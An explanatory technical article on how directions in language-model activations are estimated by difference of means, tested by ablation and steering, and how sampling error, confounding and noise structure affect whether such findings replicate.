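# How stable are directions found inside language models, and do the claims built on them replicate?

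## How a direction is estimated and tested by removing it

Interpretability research examines the numbers inside a trained machine-learning model to learn how it produces its outputs. One common method represents a concept or behaviour in a language model, such as positive sentiment or giving in to a user who objects, as a single direction in the space those numbers form. Researchers estimate the direction from examples, remove it while the model runs, and treat any change in behaviour as evidence that the model uses it. A different set of examples can give a different direction, and removing that direction can have a different effect.

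### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, these lists pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. The numbers the model computes along the way for a given input are called activations.

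Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this design in terms of a residual stream: one running vector per token, equal to the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back:

x_next = x + c

Here x is the vector that reaches the layer and c is the layer's contribution. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. A direction, as used here, is a vector of length one in this space that researchers take to stand for a concept or behaviour.

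Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared layers' contributions over about 100,000 tokens and found that in five of seven open model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. A direction that is prominent at one layer may therefore be weaker two layers later.

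### The difference of means

The usual way to estimate a direction is to average the activations of examples that have some property, average those of examples that lack it, and subtract:

d = (mean of x over examples with the property) − (mean of x over examples without it)

r = d / ‖d‖

The second line divides d by its length, so r has length one. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (Foo and Lee, 2026) uses this unpaired formula. The estimation sample is the set of examples used to compute the two averages, as distinct from the items later used to test the direction's effect. Each estimation sample yields one direction estimate. Unlimited examples of the same kind would yield the population direction, which nobody observes.

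The paired version subtracts within each pair or question first and averages afterwards:

d = average over questions k of (mean of x with the property in k − mean of x without it in k)

If every question supplies exactly one example of each kind, the two formulas give the same vector no matter how the examples are paired. They give different vectors when some questions supply more examples of one kind than the other. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) faced this problem in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*. They asked models factual questions, objected to the correct answers, and recorded whether the model switched to a wrong answer (a flip) or kept the correct one (a hold). Some questions produce far more flips than others, so an unpaired difference can separate hard questions from easy ones.

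In an invented example, a residual stream has two dimensions. The first coordinate is 1 for an easy question and 5 for a hard one, and the second is 2 before a flip and 0 before a hold. The easy question produces three holds and one flip, and the hard question produces one hold and three flips. The flips then average (4, 2) and the holds (2, 0), so the unpaired difference is (2, 2), which reflects question difficulty as much as flipping. Within each question the difference is (0, 2), so the paired average is also (0, 2), with no contribution from difficulty. Aamir and Bin Adil used the paired formula, and only on questions that had produced both outcomes.

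### Comparing two directions

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors a and b point the same way:

cos(a, b) = (a·b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The dot product a·b multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at a right angle, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. The two estimates in the example, (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), have a cosine of 0.71, so the angle between them is 45 degrees.

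In thousands of dimensions, two random vectors are almost always nearly perpendicular. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) gives a short derivation. The squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1, so in d dimensions each averages 1/d. If we rotate the space so that the first random vector lies along the first axis, the cosine between the two is the second vector's first coordinate. Its average is zero and its typical size is 1/√d, about 0.016 at 4,096 dimensions and 0.011 at 8,192.

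Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, used Llama-3.3-70B, an open Meta model of that larger width, and estimated a direction from each half of a set of 100 prompts. The cosine similarity between the two estimates, called the split-half cosine, was 0.82, against 0.01 for a random control direction. This is far above chance, but the two estimates are still about 35 degrees apart.

Exceeding the random score is also weak evidence that two directions are related, because real activations do not spread evenly over all dimensions. Patrawala and colleagues calculated that a cosine of −0.1 between uniformly random vectors in 4,096 dimensions would be a six-sigma event. When they drew vectors independently from the outputs of actual layers, a typical case of the reversal they were studying was only about a three-sigma event. Two unrelated directions from a real model can therefore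 score well above 0.01.

### Removing a direction

Directional ablation deletes an activation's component along a direction while the model runs:

x' = x − (x·r) r

The dot product x·r is the signed length of x's component along the unit vector r. The formula subtracts that component and leaves the part of x at right angles to r unchanged. The ablation effect is the resulting change in a measured behaviour or output.

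In the example, the activation (5, 2) comes from a hard question just before a flip. Removing the paired direction (0, 1) leaves (5, 0), so the flip signal is gone and the question information is intact. Removing the unpaired direction (0.71, 0.71), which was estimated from the same eight activations, subtracts 3.5 from each coordinate and leaves (1.5, −1.5). This disturbs what the model represents about the question and pushes the flip coordinate past zero.

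*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) popularised the method of estimating a direction and then ablating it. The paper reported that a single direction mediates refusal in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters.

Ablation experiments come in three versions, and papers do not always make it obvious which one they ran.

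The 2024 recipe removes **one direction at every layer**. As *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) describes it, researchers compute a candidate direction for each layer and token position, select one, and remove it at all layers and positions. Jalal-Kamali took the direction from layer 40 and removed it at all 80 layers, because later layers can write the component back if it is removed at only one. Aamir and Bin Adil removed theirs at three points inside every layer. This kind of experiment yields one ablation effect for the whole model.

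*Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) removes a concept's direction at a single chosen layer. Repeating the removal at other layers, one per run, gives a layer profile, which plots the effect of the removal against depth. Every point in the profile uses the same estimate of the direction, so an error in that estimate affects them all. A direction estimated at layer 40 may also describe the same concept poorly at layer 10.

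**Removing each layer's own direction.** Foo and Lee estimate a separate direction at every layer they test and remove each one only at its own layer. This also gives a layer profile, but each point depends on a separate estimate, so a low point can mean either that the output depends little on the concept at that layer or that the estimate was poor. Foo and Lee add that the profile shows where the output depends on the direction, which may not be where the model computes the behaviour.

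Removing a direction at every layer at once cannot show how the effect depends on where the direction is removed, because it never isolates a single layer. Plotting the effect against the layer used to estimate the direction would show only which layer gives the most effective estimate.

### The random-direction control

Any interference with a model's activations might change its behaviour, so researchers repeat the ablation with a random unit vector. Jalal-Kamali's experiment measured how often Llama answered a prompt with a clarifying question. Llama did so on 21 of 50 test prompts without ablation and on 19 of 50 with a random direction removed. The random ablation changed the wording of 42 of the 50 responses but barely changed how often Llama asked a clarifying question.

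Comparing a concept direction with only one random direction gives weak evidence. *Geometric Evolution Maps* uses ten random directions for each concept and model, and notes that even if the concept direction beats all ten, the p-value can't be lower than 1/11, or about 0.09. With twenty, the minimum would be just under 0.05.

Removing a random direction is also a weak control. In 8,192 dimensions, a random direction accounts on average for about 0.01% of an activation's squared length, so removing it changes the activation very little. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, therefore also removed random directions along which the activations vary about as much as they do along the estimated one. This did almost no damage either, which is better evidence that the effect came from the particular direction. Neither control tests replication, because both compare a single estimate of the direction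 with random ones. Removing a second estimate, made from new examples, could still do more damage than removing the same random directions, but by a much smaller margin.

### What can differ between two runs

Two research groups, or one group on two occasions, can get different results from the same procedure for at least six reasons.

- The examples may differ. Estimation samples are often small: Aamir and Bin Adil had between 17 and 84 usable questions per model.
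- The wording of the prompt may differ. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared seven types of prompt for the same behaviours and obtained clearly distinct directions.
- Researchers may read the activation at another token. The last token of the prompt is a common choice, but Foo and Lee had to average over stretches of audio at the point where speech enters their models, because no comparable token exists there.
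- The model's sampled outputs may differ, which matters when they decide which group an example belongs to. Jalal-Kamali sorted prompts by what Llama had done with them in one sampled response each. On regenerating 50 of the responses on another system, without random sampling, the study got the same label for 48.
- The arithmetic may differ. When Aamir and Bin Adil switched from 32-bit numbers to two 16-bit formats, roughly one response in ten received a different label. Directions that they computed on two types of processor at the same precision had a cosine of 1.0000, so the averaging itself is robust and the labels are the weak point. Even with random sampling switched off, repeated runs can disagree, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains. The main cause, in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, is that servers process varying numbers of requests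 together.
- The model may come from another training run. Jiang fine-tuned a small model, Pythia-160M, from four random seeds on a bracket-counting task. At the layer where ablation did most harm it cost 30 percentage points of accuracy on average, with a standard deviation of 19 across the seeds. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) finds that the residual stream varies less between retrained models than the individual attention heads, the components that move information between tokens.

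Changing the training seed tests whether the finding holds for another model. The other five concern the same model, and only some of them can change the direction. The difference of means has no random step, so the same activations give the same vector. Getting identical directions from five seeds is therefore not evidence that the direction is stable, unless the seed also chose the examples or generated the outputs used to sort them into groups. In many studies the seed controls something else, such as the random control vector or the resampling of test items for a confidence interval. Such an interval can be narrow even when the direction was estimated from a single small sample.

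### Three separate questions

Researchers check whether a direction is reproducible by estimating it again from a separate estimation sample and comparing the two estimates, for instance by their split-half cosine.

Testing whether a direction's effect is reproducible requires repeating the ablation with each new estimate of the direction. The cosine similarity between estimates can't replace this test. Braun's seven prompt types gave different directions that steered the model about equally well when added to its activations. Two similar directions could also have different effects, if the small difference between them involves something the model depends on.

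The effect of an ablation may not mean what researchers claim. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for treating an explanation of a model as a statistical estimate, stating its uncertainty and testing it against explicit alternatives. Jiang describes an alternative that ablation studies often overlook. Suppose a model stores the same fact y in two coordinates, as (y, y), and the estimated direction picks out the first. Ablation leaves (0, y). Performance then collapses if the later layers use the first coordinate and is unchanged if they use the second, although the activations still contain the fact in both cases. Jiang checked for this by removing a direction from 60 small trained models and then fitting a new probe, a simple classifier that reads the fact off the activations. In 58 of them, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original, so the size of the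 ablation effect could not show whether the model needed the fact.

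## How sampling error in a direction changes the effect of removing it

Suppose two research groups study the same model with the same prompt wording, layer and token position, and differ only in the examples they sampled. Their direction estimates will differ by chance. A short calculation gives the likely size of that difference and its effect on an ablation.

### The noise ratio

Let the estimation sample hold n pairs of examples, one with the property and one without. Subtracting within pair k gives

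Δ_k = δ + ε_k

The vector δ is the true difference, shared by every pair. Dividing it by its length gives the population direction, u = δ/‖δ‖. The vector ε_k is noise from whatever else distinguishes the two texts in pair k, such as their length or wording. It has mean zero over the population and covariance matrix Σ, which gives its variance in each direction. The trace tr(Σ), the sum of the variances over all coordinates, is the expected squared length of the noise in one pair.

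The difference of means d is the average of the Δ_k, so d = δ + e, where e is the average of the noise. If the pairs are independent, e has an expected squared length of tr(Σ)/n. The noise ratio compares this with the squared length of the true difference:

q = tr(Σ) / (n‖δ‖²)

For unpaired groups of sizes n₊ and n₋, tr(Σ₊)/n₊ + tr(Σ₋)/n₋ takes the place of tr(Σ)/n.

Suppose a model has 4,096 dimensions, with a noise variance of 1 in every coordinate and a true difference of length 16. In a single pair, the noise has a length of about 64, four times that of the true difference. Averaging 64 pairs reduces the noise to about 8, so q = 8²/16² = 0.25.

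The product nq does not depend on the sample size. It is the number of pairs at which the noise in the average is as long as the true difference, which is 16 in this model. The same ratio appears in research on training, where each update averages a gradient over a batch of examples. *OpenGNS* (2026) describes it as a noise-to-signal measure.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, computed the inverse of this product for 38 datasets in six language models. The inverse had a correlation of 0.76 with how strongly adding the direction changed the models' answers. In a synthetic test with a known true direction, it had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the estimated and true directions. This evidence is correlational and concerns adding directions, not removing them.

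### Expected cosines

The cosine between the estimate and the population direction is (d·u)/‖d‖. The numerator equals ‖δ‖ + e·u. When the noise is spread over many dimensions, very little of e lies along the single direction u. In the example e·u is typically about 0.13, against a true length of 16, so the numerator is close to ‖δ‖. Because e is nearly perpendicular to δ, Pythagoras gives the denominator: ‖d‖² ≈ ‖δ‖² + ‖e‖² ≈ ‖δ‖²(1 + q). Therefore

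cos(d, u) ≈ 1/√(1 + q)

Two estimates from separate samples have errors e₁ and e₂ that are nearly perpendicular to each other as well as to δ. Their dot product is then close to ‖δ‖², and each has length ‖δ‖√(1 + q), so

cos(d₁, d₂) ≈ 1/(1 + q)

In the invented model the two formulas give these values:

| Pairs n | Noise ratio q | Cosine with population direction | Angle to population direction | Cosine between two estimates |
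|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0.24 | 76° | 0.06 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.71 | 45° | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 27° | 0.80 |
| 256 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 14° | 0.94 |
| 1,024 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 7° | 0.98 |

The tangent of the angle equals √q, so once the angle is small, halving it takes four times as many pairs.

Published theory supports both approximations. Sansford, Whiteley and Rubin-Delanchy (2025), in *How high is 'high'?*, define an intrinsic dimension as tr(Σ) divided by the largest variance along any one direction. When this dimension is large compared with the logarithm of the number of vectors, independent noise vectors are almost perpendicular and their squared lengths are all close to tr(Σ). They also prove that noise divides the cosine between two vectors by one factor for each vector, which is √(1 + q) in the notation used here. Two noise-free copies of δ have a cosine of 1, so noise in both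 gives 1/(1 + q) and noise in one gives 1/√(1 + q). Their paper is about the shape of data clouds, so applying it to differences of means goes beyond what they did.

A related formula holds for principal components, the directions along which data vary most. Bernstein, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) show in *Principal component error in high-dimensional factor models* that noise contributes 1/(1 + SNR) to the squared sine of the error, where SNR is a signal-to-noise ratio that grows with the sample. For a difference of means, the squared sine is q/(1 + q), which has the same form with 1/q in place of the SNR.

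### From a split-half cosine to the full sample

Researchers cannot observe δ, but they can compare two halves of their data. Each half contains n/2 pairs, so its noise ratio is 2q and the expected split-half cosine is

r = 1/(1 + 2q)

Solving for q gives q = (1 − r)/(2r). Substituting this into the two earlier formulas gives

cosine between two full-size samples ≈ 2r/(1 + r)

cosine between the full-sample estimate and the population direction ≈ √(2r/(1 + r))

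The expression 2r/(1 + r) is the Spearman–Brown correction, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published in 1910 for psychological measurements. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) applies it to surveys, using 2r/(1 + r) as the reliability of a full set of answers and its square root as the correlation that a noise-free prediction would reach. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) apply the correction to directions in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, but warn that its assumptions may not hold there.

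If they hold for Jalal-Kamali's direction, the split-half cosine of 0.82 implies that directions estimated from two separate samples of 100 prompts would have a cosine of 0.90 with each other and 0.95 with the population direction. The estimate from all 100 prompts would then be about 18 degrees from the population direction, compared with 35 degrees between the estimates from the two halves.

Calculating q directly from the activations is riskier, because the measured difference of means is too long. Its expected squared length is ‖δ‖² + tr(Σ)/n, which is 320 in the 64-pair example, compared with a true value of 256. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) describes the same bias in averaged gradients and corrects for it. Without a correction, if there were no true difference, the measured squared length would be about tr(Σ)/n and the calculated q would be about 1. The formula would then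 give a cosine of 0.71 with a population direction that does not exist, while the split-half cosine would be near zero.

The Spearman–Brown step also depends on measuring agreement with a cosine. In *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, Kutlu (2026) studied centred kernel alignment, a score for how similarly two models represent a set of inputs. For that score, the correction is exact only when the ratio of noise variance to signal variance is the same in every direction. Otherwise it understates the gain from averaging, by about 0.01 in Kutlu's video data.

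### What a tilted direction removes

The next steps are elementary algebra on the ablation formula and do not come from a published paper. Let θ be the angle between the estimate r̂ and the population direction u. The hat distinguishes this unit vector from the split-half cosine r. We can write

r̂ = cosθ·u + sinθ·w

where w is a unit vector at right angles to u that points towards the sampling error. Now take an activation x = a·u + b·w, leaving out the parts perpendicular to both, which ablation does not touch. Its component along the estimate is x·r̂ = a·cosθ + b·sinθ. Subtracting that component leaves

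along u: a·sin²θ − b·sinθ·cosθ

along w: b·cos²θ − a·sinθ·cosθ

A perfect estimate has θ = 0, which leaves 0 along u and b along w. If cosθ is 0.9, slightly better than the 64-pair estimate, then sin²θ is 0.19 and sinθ·cosθ is 0.39. When the original activation has no component along w (b = 0), 19% of the target component remains after removal, and the activation gains a component of magnitude 0.39a along w. Removing the same estimate again at the next layer does not help, because the activation no longer has any component along r̂.

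The result changes a great deal when b is large. With b = 5a, the formula gives 0.19a − 1.96a = −1.77a along the target axis, so removing the estimated direction reverses the target component and makes it larger in magnitude. A second estimate, cosθ·u − sinθ·w, has the same cosine of 0.9 with the population direction but errs to the opposite side. Removing it leaves 0.19a + 1.96a = +2.15a, more than double the original component. The unpaired direction in the earlier question-difficulty example follows the same formula at 45 degrees, where a = 2 and b = 5 leave −1.5. The tilt in that example came from confounding, so a larger sample would not have corrected it.

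Whether b can be five times a depends on how the noise is distributed. Suppose the two groups in the invented model lie 8 units either side of zero along u, so a = 8, and the two members of each pair contribute equally and independently to the noise. If the noise is spread evenly, each activation has a standard deviation of only 0.7 along w. Then b is usually less than a tenth of a, and the term containing b has little effect.

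If the same total noise lies along a single axis, every estimate errs towards one end of that axis or the other. Activations have a standard deviation of about 45 along it, so b = 5a is an ordinary value. Two estimates that err in opposite directions have a cosine of only 0.62, compared with 0.81 for independent estimates with evenly spread noise. Large disagreements between ablations are therefore most likely where activations vary strongly along a few axes and the sampling error lies along them.

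### How the error reaches the model's behaviour

Removing an estimated direction at an angle θ to the true one leaves the average difference between the two groups with sinθ of its original length, or 44% when cosθ is 0.9. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) contains the closest published calculation, which is for removing attributes from the embeddings of foundation models. It rescales the data so that noise within each group has a variance of about 1 in every direction. After this rescaling, when the true difference is large, the squared length of the remaining difference depends on the dimension and the sample size, and hardly at all on the size of the original difference.

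The same calculation gives the accuracy of a linear score that uses the leftover difference. With 4,096 dimensions and 1,000 examples split evenly between the two groups, the score would rank a random example with the attribute above a random one without it 99.8% of the time. With 10,000 examples, the figure would be 82%. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* treats such figures as a rough upper limit, because a classifier would have to learn the leftover direction from its own data. A language model's later layers have fixed weights, so they may or may not respond to that direction.

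An ablation that does nothing may therefore reflect a poor estimate of the direction. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, ablating single directions in Google's Gemma-2-2b removed essentially none of the information that a classifier could decode. The paper attributes this to having too few examples (250) and concludes that the size of the effect does not indicate what the model represents.

**Other components change.** The sideways shift of 0.39a may affect features unrelated to the target. How much it matters depends on the direction of w. In *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026), disturbances along the directions that most affect the next-token prediction did orders of magnitude more harm than disturbances along other directions, at almost every layer.

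In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) added difference-of-means vectors to activations in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found a similar imbalance within the vectors. Only 1–5% of a vector's squared length lay along the model's most sensitive directions, but that part caused a disproportionate share of the change in output. A vector with that part removed had a cosine above 0.97 with the original but had noticeably different effects. The random-direction control will not reveal such side effects, because it barely disturbs the activation.

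**The behaviour has a threshold.** Suppose a model refuses a request whenever more than 0.2a of the target component remains. Removing an estimate whose cosine with the target direction is 0.90 leaves 0.19a, so the model stops refusing, but at a cosine of 0.88, 0.23a remains and the model still refuses. Far from the threshold, much larger differences between directions might have no visible effect.

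In real models, a small change in how much of a direction is present can have a large effect. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derived from a simplified transformer that a concept's probability follows an S-shaped curve as researchers add more of its direction, and they checked their theory on eleven language models. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports more abrupt responses. Two traits grew steadily stronger until a sharp cliff. For a third, moderate doses made performance worse before larger ones moved the model into a different stable behaviour. Always choosing the most likely token adds another threshold, because a tiny change in two nearly equal probabilities can change the chosen token and everything after it.

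In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) added artificial outliers to the activations used to estimate a direction until the estimate had turned by a chosen angle. They then added the tilted direction to the model's activations. The effect weakened as the angle grew, but three trials at the same angle gave widely varying results. From the algebra, we would expect this variation if the effect depends on which way the estimate tilts as well as how far, but three trials can't establish the cause.

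### Where the formulas fail

Dividing by n assumes that the noise is independent across pairs, but pairs about the same topic, or recordings of the same speaker, share some of their noise. Suppose the 64 pairs cover 16 topics, four pairs each, and half of the noise variance comes from the topic. The squared length of the noise in the average is then 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 times as large as the formula assumes. The true q is 0.63, and the expected cosine with the population direction is 0.78 instead of the 0.89 the formula gives.

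If pairs on the same topic fall into both halves, the two estimates share part of their error and the split-half cosine is too high. Said and colleagues avoid this by keeping each topic within one half. Overlapping samples also inflate the cosine, as does comparing bootstrap resamples with one another. Shared speakers had a similar effect in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026), which estimated emotion directions in a speech model from recordings of ten people. About a third of the apparent similarity between two emotions disappeared when the study built their directions from different speakers. Separating the data by topic or speaker would not remove an error common to every example.

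When noise is concentrated in a few directions, the errors in two estimates are no longer almost perpendicular. If all the noise in the 64-pair example lay on one axis, two typical estimates would have a cosine of 1.0 if they erred to the same side and 0.6 if they erred to opposite sides, rather than the 0.80 the formula gives. Lugosi and Mendelson (2020), in *Multivariate mean estimation with direction-dependent accuracy*, give a more general guarantee for a specially designed estimator, whose error along any direction depends on both the variance along that direction and the total variance.

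Real activations lie between the extremes. Patrawala and colleagues found that one layer's contributions in a Llama model cluster in roughly 500 to 800 of 4,096 dimensions. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) measured embeddings of toxic and safe text in a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and found that the top 50 directions held 40–47% of the variance, compared with the 1.2% they would hold if it were evenly spread. Several hundred dimensions are enough for the formulas to work reasonably well on average, but a few dominant axes can still make individual cosines vary widely and make b large enough to produce conflicting ablations.

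Outliers can shorten the difference of means or turn it. When Anderson and colleagues replaced up to 40% of their data with random strings of characters, it became shorter but hardly turned. Swapped labels also mostly shortened it, while examples of another behaviour turned it towards that behaviour's direction. Shortening affects ablation even though ablation uses only the unit vector, because it raises the noise ratio q. Swapping the labels of 20% of pairs leaves 60% of the true difference, which multiplies q by 1/0.6², or about 2.8. The experiments had 800 training pairs, enough for such an increase to matter little, but in the 64-pair example it would lower the cosine with the population direction from 0.89 to 0.77. Anderson and colleagues found that a robust average that gives less weight to distant points repaired much of the damage, but most of the robust methods they tried did not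 help.

Adding data may also change the mix of examples. In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026), doubling a set of 50 labelled examples lowered the direction's signal-to-noise ratio in every configuration tested. The paper suggests that the larger sets included more borderline questions. In *Rare-Tail Statistics For Learning Biased Gaussian Halfspaces with Label Noise*, Mazumdar, Mukherjee and Vardhan (2026) prove that the choice of examples can matter more than their number. When one class is rare, its members carry most of the information about the direction, and including the common class in the average adds mostly noise. If the rare class makes up 1% of the data, averaging only its examples requires a total sample roughly a hundred times smaller than averaging both classes. This advantage disappears if labels are wrong at a constant rate everywhere.

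Two prompt wordings may have different population directions. If they do, their estimates will not fully agree at any sample size. For example, if the population directions have a cosine of 0.7 and each estimate has a noise ratio of 0.25, the expected cosine between the estimates is 0.7/1.25 = 0.56. Collecting more examples with the same two wordings raises the expected cosine towards 0.7 but not above it.

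## Steering vectors for 36 behaviours: sample size and equivalent directions

Much of the evidence on how directions vary comes from steering, in which researchers add a direction to a model's activations instead of removing it:

x' = x + λd

Here d, called a steering vector, is usually the difference of means at its original length, and the multiplier λ sets the steering strength. A positive λ should make the behaviour more likely, and a negative λ should make it less likely.

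Errors in the direction affect steering less than ablation, so a direction that works well for steering may work badly for ablation. Since d = δ + e, steering adds the true difference λδ in full, plus a sideways shift λe that is the same for every input. In the earlier 64-pair example, with a noise ratio of 0.25, that shift is half as long as the true difference. Ablation subtracts (x·r)r, which depends on the activation, so the error also changes how much of the target component ablation removes.

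### Effects that vary from input to input

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested steering on 40 datasets, most of them from a collection of questions about a model's personality and attitudes, using Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. They took the model's score for the answer that matched the behaviour, subtracted its score for the other answer, and measured how this difference changed with λ. The average effect can hide failures on individual inputs. In several datasets, steering moved almost half of the inputs the wrong way.

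Some of this variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues randomised whether A or B stood for the behaviour so that the vector would not simply encode a letter, but the models were still easier to steer towards one letter than the other. The easier letter differed between datasets. Datasets that were hard to steer in one model also tended to be hard in the other, which suggests that the difficulty comes largely from the behaviour or its examples.

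### How many pairs a stable vector needs

Braun used Llama-2-7B-Chat to study 36 datasets from the same collection. One offers the model 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week, to test whether it prefers quick rewards. The two prompts in each pair contain the same question followed by different answers, and Braun recorded the layer 13 activation at the answer.

For each behaviour, Braun computed a reference vector from 500 pairs. Braun then drew random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, 25 times at each size, and compared the vector from each subset with the reference. For most behaviours, the average cosine was above 0.9 at 100 pairs and above 0.95 at 150. Braun concluded that about 150 pairs are enough for most behaviours and used 250 in the other experiments.

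These cosines overstate how well two separate samples would agree, because every subset came from the 500 pairs behind the reference. A subset of 100 supplies a fifth of the reference's noise:

e₅₀₀ = 0.2 e₁₀₀ + 0.8 e₄₀₀

The vector e₄₀₀ is the average noise in the other 400 pairs. It is nearly perpendicular to e₁₀₀, so the dot product of e₁₀₀ and e₅₀₀ is about 0.2‖e₁₀₀‖². That equals 0.2q₁₀₀‖δ‖², or q₅₀₀‖δ‖², because five times as many pairs give a fifth of the noise ratio. The dot product of the two steering vectors is then (1 + q₅₀₀)‖δ‖², and dividing by their lengths gives

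cos(d₁₀₀, d₅₀₀) ≈ √((1 + q₅₀₀)/(1 + q₁₀₀))

If this cosine is 0.90, then 0.81(1 + q₁₀₀) = 1 + 0.2q₁₀₀, so q₁₀₀ is about 0.31. Under the noise model from the previous section, two separate samples of 100 would have a cosine of

1/(1 + q₁₀₀) ≈ 0.76

The angle between the two vectors is about 40 degrees, compared with 26 degrees for a cosine of 0.90. Part of the difference comes from the overlap and part from the reference's larger size, since a separate reference of 500 pairs would give a cosine of 0.85. For 150 pairs, the same correction lowers the cosine from 0.95 to 0.86.

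The 0.76 applies to a behaviour that only just reaches 0.90, and most do better. Braun's data allow a separate check, because noisy pairs partly cancel when averaged and leave a short steering vector. The difference within a single pair was typically about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours, and more than four times as long for the least steerable. If these lengths vary little within a dataset, as Braun found, the squared ratio is about (1 + q₁)/(1 + q₁/500), where q₁ is the noise ratio of one pair. Solving for q₁ gives these values:

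| Length of one pair's difference relative to the vector | q₁₀₀ | Cosine of 100 pairs with the 500 containing them | Two separate samples of 100 | Two separate samples of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| 5.5 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.89 |

Braun's choice of 250 pairs therefore looks reasonable for most of these behaviours, but 100 pairs can leave a substantial error for the noisier ones.

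Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim in a workshop paper from the same project, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. They report that with 200 to 500 examples, vectors for the same type of prompt have cosines above 0.99, which makes resampling redundant. By the estimates in the table, only the most consistent behaviours would reach about 0.99 with separate samples of 250. Overlap between samples may explain some of the gap, since two random draws of 500 from a dataset of 1,000 share about half their pairs. The paper also found that with only 5 to 30 examples, vectors for one prompt type varied so widely that the variation hid any difference between prompt types.

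Separate samples can agree much less than this. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* estimated each emotion direction in a speech model twice, from different halves of its ten speakers. The two estimates for anger had a cosine of 0.65, while anger from one half and surprise from the other had a cosine of 0.60. The two estimates for happiness had a cosine of 0.60, compared with 0.59 between happiness and surprise. Sadness was much more distinct, with a gap of 0.58 between its cosine with itself and its cosine with the nearest other emotion. The small gaps occurred for emotions whose vectors failed to produce the intended emotion. The 0.65 alone could suggest that the anger direction is fairly stable, but it doesn't show that the direction barely differs from the one for surprise.

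### What predicts reliable steering

Braun found two measures that predicted which behaviours would steer reliably. One is directional agreement, the average cosine between each pair's difference and the steering vector. Behaviours with higher agreement had larger average effects and fewer inputs that moved the wrong way. Their vectors also stabilised with fewer examples, as we would expect from the noise model, where agreement is about 1/√(1 + q₁). This formula gives 0.5 for the first row of the table and 0.25 for the second.

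The other measure is how well the steering direction separates activations with and without the behaviour, relative to the spread within each group. Good separation also predicted larger and more reliable effects. Braun repeated the analysis along directions fitted to separate the two groups, and found little or no overlap even for behaviours that steered poorly. That is weak evidence of a clear representation, because a flat boundary can almost always separate 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions, even if their labels are random.

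Steering was much more reliable for some behaviours than for others. For the six most steerable behaviours, it raised the score difference by 2.1 to 3.2 on average and moved roughly 10% to 23% of inputs the wrong way. For the six least steerable, about half of inputs moved the wrong way, and the average effect was negative with some types of prompt.

Sampling error probably explains little of this. Even in the noisiest row of the table, a vector from 250 pairs would have a cosine of about 0.94 with the population direction. Braun's explanation is that a single direction describes some behaviours poorly because different questions require different changes to the activation. Braun acknowledges that the evidence is correlational, and a third factor could produce both high agreement and reliable steering.

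Larger samples improved steering in *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), even though the measured difference between the groups shrank. The noise model predicts this shrinkage, because sampling error makes a small sample's difference of means too long. A long difference of means is therefore not a sign of a good direction. Vectors from small samples worked best at low strengths, while those from larger samples kept improving as the strength rose. The noise model may also explain this, since raising the strength λ multiplies the larger sideways error in small-sample vectors.

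### When the examples are wrong

In the corruption experiments described earlier, Anderson and colleagues also measured how well the corrupted vectors steered, for six behaviours in three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Steering still mostly worked when up to 10–20% of the pairs were corrupted. Beyond that, the result depended on the kind of corruption.

Random text in the training data did little harm. Swapping the labels on more than about 20% of pairs weakened steering for most behaviours. Examples of a different behaviour had the strongest effect, because they could weaken the intended behaviour while introducing the other. The intended behaviour often changed only slightly, so someone checking only that behaviour could miss the contamination. When Anderson and colleagues increased the training set from 800 pairs to 8,068, the results varied less between runs, but the corruption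 still had a clear effect.

The robust average is called the Lee–Valiant estimator. With up to 30% random text, the vector it produced steered as well as one computed from the clean pairs alone. It also recovered most of the loss from swapped labels, except at 40% corruption.

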